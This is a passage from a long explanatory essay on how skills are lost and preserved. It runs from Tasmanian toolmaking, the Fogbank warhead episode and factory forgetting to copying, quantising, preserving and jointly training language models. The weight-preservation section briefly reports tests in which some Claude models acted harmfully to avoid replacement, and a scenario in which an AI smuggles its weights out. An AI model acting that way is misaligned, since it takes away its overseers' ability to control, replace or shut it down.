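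In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that models using population size to explain archaeological change work only under implausible conditions, and that evidence from archaeology and living peoples contradicts them. The models' results depend heavily on who learns from whom. If most people learn from their parents, the best toolmaker has much less influence.

Henrich concluded that learning from parents slows the change in skill without moving the critical population size. However, his formula gives no change when everyone learns from their parents, so it assumes that children lose no skill on average. If children lose as much skill copying a parent as copying an expert, and half of learning is from parents, the critical size in the example above rises from about 1,670 to about 2.8 million.

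Henrich and others who work on these models replied that what matters is how many people learn from one another, which can differ greatly from the size of a single community. They also cited laboratory experiments and a study of ten Pacific island societies in which larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. That evidence makes a general link between population size and skill plausible. Tasmania is a weaker case because it differed from its neighbours in both population and isolation, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

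### Fogbank

The United States government lost and recovered a manufacturing skill within about twenty years, and the episode is much better documented than the Tasmanian case. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The programme needed new supplies of Fogbank, a material whose composition and purpose are secret.

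*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the US nuclear weapons agency had kept few records when it made Fogbank, a warhead material, in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had since retired or left. The factory had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

NNSA recognised the danger at the start and sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other weapons programmes, then restarted some of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could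 do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

In March 2007 the agency found that the final batches were faulty. Its emergency effort, called Code Blue, failed to fix the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to the production problems and $23 million to reviving the substitute. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on stand-by, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

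"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in a Los Alamos weapons journal, traced the problem to an impurity in one of the raw materials used in the 1980s. The finished product needed the impurity, but the new factory purified the raw material more thoroughly and removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity was important, so better records of the recipe would probably still have left it out. Engineers had to analyse the material and the process to find the cause before they could adjust production.

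In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it had not forgotten the recipe and blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complex production line. It agreed that retirements had made the job harder, and it called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The agency may well have had a recipe, but the recipe did not produce usable Fogbank in the new factory.

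Successful production began in spring 2008, about two years after the new factory opened, which is roughly how long NNSA had expected relearning to take. GAO noted that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. On that reading, poor management caused the lost year. NNSA had laboratories, a pilot plant and plenty of money, and it was able to recover the skill at a price.

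### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Before the Fogbank trouble began, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons altogether. They were disputing the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb because its physics is in textbooks. Drawing on the history of how weapons spread and on designers' recollections, they argued that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which will die with them if they stop work without training successors.

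Later designers could start again, but they would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons. The Independent explained this argument to general readers in 1995, comparing the work to the original invention and calling it much harder than people commonly think.

The early history of nuclear weapons is some evidence that building them depends on tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the American design and still needed four years after the war to test a bomb. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, tested its first in 1952. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, which takes years however skilled the designers are, so the delays cannot show how much was due to a lack of tacit knowledge.

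Fogbank supports part of the argument, because skilled engineers with some records and a working pilot plant still had to rediscover a step. It also shows how much an organisation can rely on its other skills after losing one. By 2007 the computer models at Los Alamos had improved enough to give engineers more confidence in a substitute that they could not have assessed properly in 2000. MacKenzie and Spinardi called their own conclusion "qualified", which is important because a country that had dismantled its weapons could still have physicists, metalworkers, better computers and the knowledge that a bomb is possible.

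### How fast factories forget

Fogbank and Tasmania are single cases, so they cannot show how quickly skill usually fades. Economists have tried to measure this in factories by counting the hours of labour needed for each unit of output. These hours normally fall as a factory gains experience. The traditional learning curve relates them to the factory's total past output, which assumes that experience is never lost.

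In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested the assumption on the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Because many yards built the same design, they could compare output month by month, allowing for labour and shipbuilding berths. They replaced total past output with a stock of experience that can shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

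Here K is the yard's stock of experience, q is the month's new output, and λ is the share of last month's experience that the yard keeps. The estimate of λ was about 0.75, so a yard lost about a quarter of its experience every month. After a year without production, it would have had 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent, left.

Lanier Benkard (2000) found much slower forgetting at Lockheed, which built 250 TriStar airliners between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. The learning curve explains why hours per aircraft fell at first, but not why they rose when orders dropped in the 1970s. After also allowing for differences between versions of the aircraft, Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost almost 40 per cent of its experience each year. He pointed to layoffs and staff turnover as likely causes.

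Peter Thompson challenged the shipyard figures using government archives. In 2001 he showed that investment in equipment accounted for a large part of the productivity gains that earlier researchers had credited to learning. In 2007 he estimated forgetting at about 3.6 to 5.7 per cent a month, far below a quarter.

Productivity does not fall in proportion to lost experience. The last column below shows how much more labour a unit would need after a year without production, assuming the common rule of thumb that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per unit by 20 per cent.

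| Estimate | Industry | Experience left after a year without production | Extra labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 3% | about 200% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 49–64% | 15–25% |
| Benkard | TriStar airliners | 61% | about 17% |

Thompson's and Benkard's figures are surprisingly close, given how different the products were. But hours per unit can rise for reasons other than forgetting. A company that keeps skilled workers through a slump will use more hours on each aircraft because there are fewer aircraft to work on. To estimate the rate of forgetting correctly, a model must separate this effect from lost skill, which is difficult because a factory's output and staffing usually fall together.

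### Keeping a skill alive

The most direct way to keep a skill is to keep using it, but organisations often find this hard to justify when nobody needs the product. NNSA's pilot plant for Fogbank was valuable because work there after 2004 showed which techniques most affected quality, but the plant was easy to cut when another programme needed money. Keeping the Pantex plant ready for a year cost more than fixing the Fogbank production problems, although much of that money presumably paid for the plant as well as its people.

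Archives and training cost less. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, including a research centre for its historical records and new methods of teaching weapons staff. Written records would have spared NNSA some of its trouble. They are least useful for steps nobody noticed, where samples of the product and raw materials help more because a later chemist can analyse them.

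Some factories depend less on particular people because they build what workers learn into the equipment and procedures. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson tracked defects at a car assembly plant and found that when a second shift started, its workers soon did about as well as those on the first shift. The first shift had already found many of the faults, and managers had changed the line to prevent them. Storing skill this way protects it when workers leave, but not when the plant closes.

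Outside contact can restore a skill as well as preserve it. Argote and colleagues found that shipyards that started production later were more productive from the start, so they had evidently learned something from the earlier yards. Once production was under way, they no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards were learning. Henrich also describes the Banks Islands in the Pacific, whose people lost the skill of building canoes but had begun to recover it by the middle of the nineteenth century. Their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not travel beyond the local islands.

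Another approach is to do the work on a schedule, whether or not anybody needs the result. At the Ise shrine in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main wooden halls every twenty years, so someone who assists at one rebuilding can lead the next. The custom goes back to the seventh century, but civil wars interrupted it for more than a hundred years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. No hall from before the gap survives to show how much of the original method carpenters recovered when they resumed.

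## Copying a trained model

The carpenters at Ise keep their skill by using it every twenty years, but a company can keep a trained language model by storing a few files, without ever running it. The largest files hold the weights in a fixed order. A much smaller file describes the network's structure, such as its number of layers, and another lists the tokens the model can read and write. To run the model, a computer needs only these files and a program that does the multiplications in the right order.

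To copy the model, an engineer sends its files to a second computer. That computer calculates a checksum, a short code that would almost certainly be different if a single bit had changed in transit, and compares it with the original's checksum. It then loads the weights into its processors' memory. Both computers now calculate the same probabilities for the same text, apart from small rounding differences.

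People can copy a model without understanding it. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) compares weights with oral tradition, writing and program code as ways of holding knowledge. Weights last as well as print and people can copy them bit for bit, but nobody can look up a particular fact in them or trace where it came from. Researchers can sometimes correct a single fact, though the correction rarely reaches other facts that depend on it. These problems would severely hamper a teacher, who has to know what to tell the pupil, but they don't affect copying, which duplicates every weight regardless of what it does.

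Copying a trained model avoids the problem of tacit knowledge because the person copying the file doesn't have to choose what to include. The builders of the TEA laser and the makers of Fogbank could not record details whose importance they had missed. The British group whose seemingly exact copy of a laser failed could check only the features they thought of checking, whereas a computer can check every digit of a file.

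Errors don't build up when a model is copied either, because even the five-thousandth copy of a file is the same as the original. In the knapping experiment at St Andrews, by contrast, the benefit of teaching had gone by the fifth person in the chain.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the exact copying of an AI system lossless replication. It is one of six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that they expect to grow with computing power. The others are faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move from one computer to another, and rapid sharing of experience. Replication includes a running system's memory state as well as its weights, so engineers can pause the system, restore it from a backup, or start a hundred duplicates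 halfway through a job.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Exact copying is possible because digital hardware hides the differences between one chip and the next, which takes energy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, bases an argument about machines and brains on this trade-off. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he calls digital computation immortal, because the same model can run on physically different machines and so outlives any of them. He calls the alternative mortal computation.

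A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage, so small variations between transistors don't matter as long as every voltage stays on the correct side of the threshold. But multiplying two numbers this way means switching hundreds or thousands of transistors. An analogue circuit can do the same job with a resistor, because the current through it equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance. Currents add where wires join, so the circuit does a network's multiplications and additions in one physical step, using very little power.

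The drawback is that no two resistors are quite alike. Suppose a connection on one chip passes 10 per cent more current than its setting implies, and the network works best when that connection acts as a weight of 0.50. Training on the chip will leave the setting at about 0.455, because 0.455 × 1.1 is about 0.50. If an engineer copies that setting to a chip where the same connection passes 10 per cent less current than it should, the weight will be about 0.41. With similar errors in billions of other connections, the copy would probably be useless.

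In Hinton's version, the hardware goes further and uses whatever odd properties its parts happen to have. What it learns then works only on that piece of hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. A newer machine can learn by mimicking the older one's outputs, but Hinton writes that education "is a slow and painful process". Brains have the same limitation. *We Do Need to Talk!*, Art Dog Istanbul magazine's account of the argument, describes the compensation as low power use, since a brain runs on 30 watts. A server with eight high-end AI chips can draw 10 kilowatts, as much as some 330 brains, although it can answer many people at once.

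Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and he sees its energy use as the main drawback. According to TMTPost, he said in a 2025 speech that digital intelligence would surpass biological systems if energy were no constraint.

The argument explains well why people cannot copy skills from brain to brain, but it is less convincing as a claim that all efficient hardware must be mortal. An engineer could measure every connection on both analogue chips and correct for the differences, at least where each connection behaves simply and steadily, though the measuring would offset some of the efficiency gain. Engineers could also train the model in advance to tolerate variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) mentions earlier work that fine-tuned language models to withstand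 the noise of analogue hardware. A model trained this way could run on many imperfect chips, but it would lose the benefits of adapting closely to one.

Learning on analogue hardware is also an unsolved problem. Developers calculate gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through every step of the network's calculation and so needs an accurate description of what each step did. Developers don't have that description for a chip with unknown quirks. Hinton acknowledges that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue machines. Genewein and colleagues say only that analogue computation could be more energy efficient "in principle". Apart from brains, the analogue machines in this comparison mostly don't exist yet.

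### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it in a little over 13 minutes. At Patel's estimate of 5 trillion weights for a frontier model, the transfer takes about 67 minutes. The link is about 256 million times faster than speech, which at 39 bits a second would need the 6,500 years mentioned earlier to convey one terabyte.

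That number greatly overstates the advantage, because the size of a weight file doesn't measure how much skill it holds. An untrained network with a trillion random weights also takes 13 minutes to send, and it can't do anything. The file also has to be long because the receiving computer, unlike a pupil, starts with nothing.

It would be fairer to compare how long a person and a copied model each take before they can do the job. If a profession takes ten years to learn and a copied model can start work after 13 minutes, the ratio is about 400,000 to one. The ratio for reading is smaller. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books in seconds. A person reading three books of 100,000 words at 250 words a minute needs 20 hours, so if the model takes ten seconds, it is about 7,000 times faster. This comparison assumes that both readers already know the language,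 and it doesn't measure how much either has learned.

The gap is still very large on all of these measures. Copying a model is easy mainly because the copy needs no training, and a faster network connection would add little to that advantage. An organisation that wants another expert has to wait for someone to become one, but a developer can add another copy of a model with just the file and the hardware to run it. The hardware soon becomes the larger expense. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary hard disk, but engineers have to spread the model across the fast memory of several expensive chips to run it at a useful speed.

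### Lower-precision copies

Quantisation can make a model cheaper to store and run by rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. Developers often train with 16 or more bits per weight and then release or run versions at 8 or 4. A weight can take 256 values with 8 bits, but only 16 with 4. If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding to 8 bits changes a weight of 0.42 by less than 0.004. At 4 bits the nearest value is 0.467, an error of about 11 per cent.

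Developers generally find that good 8-bit versions perform nearly as well as the original, that 4-bit versions lose somewhat more, and that quality drops quickly below 4 bits. The rounding errors partly cancel because each output depends on many weights. A model that keeps its average test score may still do worse on rare facts or long calculations.

A 4-bit version of the trillion-weight model takes under seven minutes to send, half as long as the 8-bit version, and performs most of the same tasks. That is another reason not to measure skill in bits. But nobody can recover the original from the 4-bit version alone. Because quantisation permanently loses information, it is closer to human transmission than plain copying is. Unlike a human pupil's skill, though, the 4-bit model can then be copied any number of times with no further loss.

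### Why identical weights can give different answers

Two copies of a model often respond differently to the same question, as does one copy asked twice. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the program running the model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the network gives. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

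Answers can vary even then. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. This is partly because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

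The order of addition does not change by itself, however. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a graphics chip repeats the same large multiplication a thousand times on the same data and gets identical bits each time. But servers process many users' requests in batches, and the software chooses the order to suit the batch size. The lab concludes, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), that answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it.

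Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how batching affects 32,640 predictions by a small open model with half a billion weights. Repeating a prediction by itself always gave the same result. Running it in a batch of 32 changed the model's top choice 45 times in one 16-bit number format and 320 times in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format that developers commonly use to run models. The top choice never changed with 32-bit numbers, but they take about twice the memory and computing. In a separate run, every change occurred where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores.

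The 320 changes amount to about one token in a hundred. If the changes were independent, an answer of 100 tokens would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Because the model predicts each token from the text before it, one change can alter the rest of the answer. In tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of answers differed somewhere depending on whether the model ran alone or in a batch. Training the model to choose more decisively cut this to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Different wording often leads to the same final answer, so these figures don't measure how often the model's skill varied.

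Copying causes none of this variation in a model's answers. An expert's strikes on a flint also vary, but an apprentice learns from those varying strikes, while an engineer duplicates the weights that produce the model's answers.

### What a copy of the weights leaves out

When a model has spent a week helping a team with a project, much of what it has picked up is in the text of its conversations, which a new copy of the weights does not include. Many products also keep memory files, which are notes that the system writes in one session and loads in the next. These are also stored outside the weights. Engineers can copy both the conversations and the memory files, but they often have reason not to, because the files contain one customer's private information.

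Much of what a working system can do depends on the software around the model, such as its instructions, a search engine, a company database or a program that runs code. It also depends on passwords and permissions. A bank that lets one copy of a model make payments has not authorised every other copy to do so. A newly hired accountant likewise has the skill to do the books but does not yet have access to the company's money.

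Monperrus's study of coding agents (language models that write and run programs) gives some idea of how much they learn on the job. He examined 29,260 sessions of the agents he had used between February and October 2026. For about 7,900 of these sessions, he checked whether the saved code contained names or numbers that first appeared when the agent ran a program. One agent, for instance, created a channel in the messaging service Telegram to see how the service replied, then wrote code to read the reply. At least 11.6 per cent of saved edits contained something learned this way, and those edits made up 27.9 per cent of the saved lines. When he matched each session with an unrelated one, only 0.12 per cent of edits showed such links, so chance explains few of the links he found within sessions.

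The 27.9 per cent includes every line of an edit in which even one such item appears, so it probably overstates how much of the text depended on the discovery. The data also come from a single researcher's projects, but they show that a useful share of what an agent learns ends up in the project's files. Anyone who copies only the weights will leave it behind. Copying the files as well solves only part of the problem, because some of what they contain applies only where the agent learned it. Similarly, ATLAS, a library for matrix calculations, times many routines during installation and keeps the fastest, so the same tests produce a different library on a different computer.

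Other local knowledge is never written down. Copying a model preserves what it has learned but can't add this missing knowledge. If a factory's workers have never recorded which machine needs a gentler start, no model has learned it from their documents, and neither will any copy. For the same reason, copying would not have saved Fogbank. None of the workers knew about the impurity, so a model trained on every document in the plant would not have learned about it.

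### How a stored model can be lost

A skill stored in a file does not fade from lack of use the way Lockheed's did, because weights that nobody has run for ten years are unchanged. In the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton says models can survive the total destruction of their hardware so long as the connection strengths "are stored somewhere". In 2023 he added that someone must also find other hardware able to run the same instructions, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

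If a developer deletes the last copy of a model, the whole model is lost at once. Human skills usually disappear more slowly, and some of the people who remain can often rebuild part of what was lost. A developer that still has the training data and code could train a similar model at roughly the original cost, but would be unlikely to get the same one. The risk of loss is smallest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and thousands of people may hold copies. Companies that keep their weights secret have a reason to hold few copies, since each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

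Some developers have begun to treat preserving models as an obligation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cites tests in which some Claude models behaved harmfully to avoid being replaced. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy and said it went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

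The promise lasts only as long as the company, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the models. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Storage is a small part of this, because each available model needs chips ready to run it even if few people use it. So most old models will survive as files that the public cannot use. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request, but did not commit to doing the same for every future model.

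There can also be good reasons to destroy weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, so that its developer has to shut it down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. He thinks Anthropic should break its promise to preserve weights in that case. The argument applies to only a few models, but a skill that can be copied easily and exactly is harder to get rid of than the knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers carry in their heads.

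Weights are also useless without the software that interprets them, and a program that multiplies them in the wrong order produces nonsense. Programs depend on other programs, which their makers change or abandon, and some depend on particular chips. This problem is easier to solve than Fogbank's, because a digital calculation has an exact definition. If the developer keeps the code along with the weights, later engineers can rewrite it for new machines or build software that imitates the old ones, and check their work against stored examples of the model's output. Small differences in rounding may remain.

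A model can also become less useful as the world changes, even if its files stay the same. Monperrus cites earlier research showing that language models predict text written after their training period worse than text written before it. To see how quickly knowledge goes out of date in his own field, he reran a sample of 400 small programs that agents had used to find something out. Most of the repeats were uninformative, often because the test environment could not reproduce the original conditions, but 109 gave a clear result. Of these, 78 gave the same answer as before. In the other 31, somebody had upgraded a tool, enlarged a dataset or changed the code in question. Over the eight months studied, older findings were no more likely to have become wrong than newer ones, which suggests that this kind of knowledge goes out of date because of particular events rather than steadily over time.

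Program code can include tests that fail when a tool it depends on changes, but model weights have no equivalent. A model that engineers restore after ten years will describe an old version of a tool as fluently as it did on the day they stored it. An expert who kept working through those years would have noticed the new version the first time the old commands stopped working.

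## Pooling what many copies learn

An exact copy of a model has no skill that the original lacked. But a developer can give each copy different data and combine what they learn, so that every copy benefits from data it never processed. Developers train nearly all large models this way.

### One step of shared training

Suppose a developer runs four copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. In data-parallel training, the usual method, a program splits every batch of text into four equal parts and gives one to each copy. Each copy predicts the text in its part, and its chips calculate a gradient from the errors. The chips then exchange and average these gradients, and all four copies make the same change to their weights.

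Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 in four copies that each process different text. Its gradients might be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which average 0.15. If the program moves the weight by a tenth of the average gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss, the weight becomes 0.485 in all four copies. Without averaging, it would become 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.51, and the copies would drift further apart with every step.

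The average of the four gradients equals the gradient for the whole batch, so the four copies learn what one copy would have learned from all the text. They take about a quarter of the time if they can exchange gradients quickly.

Hinton says this averaging is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In his abstract for the University of Bristol, he says it makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. In a 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said copies with a trillion connections would be exchanging "of the order of a trillion bits".

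He gets this figure by counting roughly one bit for each weight. Developers often use 16 bits for each number in the gradient, which would make it 16 trillion. But the number of bits exchanged does not measure how much the copies learn, just as the size of a weight file does not measure skill. Each gradient mixes generally useful information with quirks of the text it came from, and most of the bits exchanged turn out to be unnecessary.

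### Communicating less often

Exchanging gradients at every step works well when the chips are in one building with fast connections, but over the internet it would leave them idle most of the time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which each batch takes 4 seconds to process and each exchange takes 60, so the chips work only 6.25 per cent of the time. If they exchange once every 500 batches, or after about 33 minutes of processing, they work more than 97 per cent of the time.

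Copies that train separately for 500 steps end up with different weights. Training separately for one step does no harm in the example above, since the average of 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.51 is also 0.485. After many steps, though, each copy is calculating its gradients from weights that the others don't have, and simply averaging the results gives a worse model.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a better way to combine copies of a model that train separately. Each group of chips, called a worker, starts from the same weights, trains alone for many steps and then calculates how much its weights have changed. A program averages these changes across the workers, treats the average as a gradient and takes one large step from the shared starting weights. This step has momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier steps. Every worker then starts again from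 the new weights. With eight workers, this method matched standard training while communicating 500 times less.

The workers drift further apart the longer they train alone, which makes their average a poorer guide to the next step (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found that this does less harm in larger models. With eight workers exchanging every 30 steps, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in standard training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two workers and several billion weights, the method did slightly better than standard training.

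Even so, every worker in these versions has to wait for the slowest one. A Google team removed the wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its workers send their weights a piece at a time to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more influence to workers that have processed more text. The team used eight workers to train a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for standard training, and its training needed about a hundredth of the network capacity. The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails roughly every 26 seconds. The new method did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for standard training.

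Other researchers no longer require the copies to match exactly. In *NoLoCo* (2025) the workers never synchronise all their weights, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange with a partial one that keeps the differences between copies small.

The largest models in the Google and scaling experiments had about 10 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) also points out that researchers have mostly compared losses and paid less attention to performance after fine-tuning. The Google team reports that its method does not harm later training. Still, the results show that copies can share nearly everything useful with far fewer bits than Hinton counts.

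### How many copies are worth having

With more copies, a developer can process a larger batch at each step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how large a batch is worth using.

The gradient from one training example has a part that would help on all the data and a part that suits only that example. Averaging over B examples keeps the first part and divides the variance of the second by B. A bigger batch therefore helps a lot while the second part dominates, and hardly at all once averaging has removed most of it.

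The gradient noise scale is roughly the batch size at which the useful part and the accidental part are equally strong. Its simplified form is:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the gradient over all the data, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) is how much the gradients of single examples vary around G, added up over all the weights. With the best step size, the expected improvement in the loss from one step is:

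ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL_max is the improvement that a perfectly accurate gradient would give. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of it. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 per cent, so ten times the computing gives less than twice the improvement.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level of performance:

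(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps a training run would need with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. With a batch ten times that size, the run needs 1.1 × S_min steps, close to the minimum, but 11 × E_min examples.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
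|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |
| A hundred times | 1.01 | 101 |

For example, suppose a skill takes at least a million examples and at least 1,000 steps to learn, so the critical batch size is 1,000. One copy processing 100 examples at a time needs 11,000 steps and 1.1 million examples. A hundred such copies working together need 1,100 steps and 11 million examples in total, so they finish in a tenth of the time but use ten times as much data. Ten thousand copies would cut the time by less than another tenth and use about a billion examples.

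Pooling makes learning faster, but it cannot reduce the number of examples needed below E_min, and past the critical size it makes the model much less sample-efficient. Each copy still needs little experience of its own. If a thousand robots share a million attempts at a task, each makes only a thousand, so an owner who watches one robot will think it learns quickly. This depends on the other 999 facing much the same task.

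McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, text prediction and games. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, although they admit to making "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation. The critical size was about 20 for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers, and more than 10 million observations for the five-a-side video game Dota 2. It also tended to grow tenfold or more during training, as the model learned the obvious things and only subtler ones remained. So large numbers of copies are most useful for difficult skills and late in training.

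### Looking for exceptions

Later researchers have mostly raised the critical batch size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that it depends on the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam, the rule most language model developers use, tolerates much larger batches than plain gradient descent.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) that the critical batch size, roughly the most data a developer can usefully process at once, depends mainly on the amount of training data and not on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from that work, in which the critical batch is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. That gives about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion, and 4.1 million for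 a run on 152 billion. With 152 times as much data, a developer can usefully process only about 11 times as much at once, so the run needs about 14 times as many steps, which have to happen one after another.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly. They took saved versions of two open models from different points in training, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. The gradient noise scale, the 2018 shortcut for estimating it, had given values several orders of magnitude too low. By starting with small batches and doubling their size twice, the team trained a model in 43 per cent fewer steps with a slightly lower loss. The saving was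 again only in steps, since the number of tokens stayed the same.

The closest thing to an exception comes from Charles and colleagues, who found that DiLoCo with a single worker beat standard training at every model size they tuned, by 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the loss on the same number of tokens. However, a single worker has no other copies to pool with. The gain came from the extra momentum step, which amounts to a slightly better learning rule. When the team split the same tokens among two, four and then eight workers, the loss rose each time.

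### Learning after release

A company's models encounter new situations in conversations with millions of users after release, but they learn almost nothing lasting from these conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a company stops changing a frontier model's weights when it deploys the model. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights. This is partly a safeguard, since hostile users could otherwise train the model to be racist.

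Continual learning would mean updating the weights from this experience without losing earlier skills. For now, products mostly rely on in-context learning and memory files.

In-context learning needs very little data but a great deal of memory. As a model processes a conversation, its chips store a set of numbers for every token so that the model can refer back to it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that these numbers take up 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, because each of its 80 layers keeps 2,048 numbers of two bytes. In pretraining, 15 trillion tokens went into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. Patel puts the in-context figure at 35 million times the pretraining figure.

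This ratio exaggerates the difference in information. Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 possible tokens, so a token of text carries at most 17 bits. The chips calculate the 320 kilobytes from the text and can do so again whenever needed. Still, after about 430,000 tokens, the stored numbers take up more memory than the model's weights.

Memory files need far fewer resources because they are just text. A model that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes a day would take 250 working days to fill half of a million-token context, and it could keep longer documents on disk to look up when needed. But notes can record only what the model can put into words. Patel compares this to a student trying the saxophone for the first time, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to another beginner. Notes work well for facts such as a customer's preferred format or the location of a file. For a skill, they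 have the same weakness as the articles that did not enable readers to build working lasers.

A few products do update their weights from use. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It learns from which of its suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. The company can pool these responses because they all show the same thing, whether the programmer wanted the edit. A programmer who triggered 1,000 suggestions a day would need about 1,100 years to supply one day's worth.

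### Why learning for one user is harder

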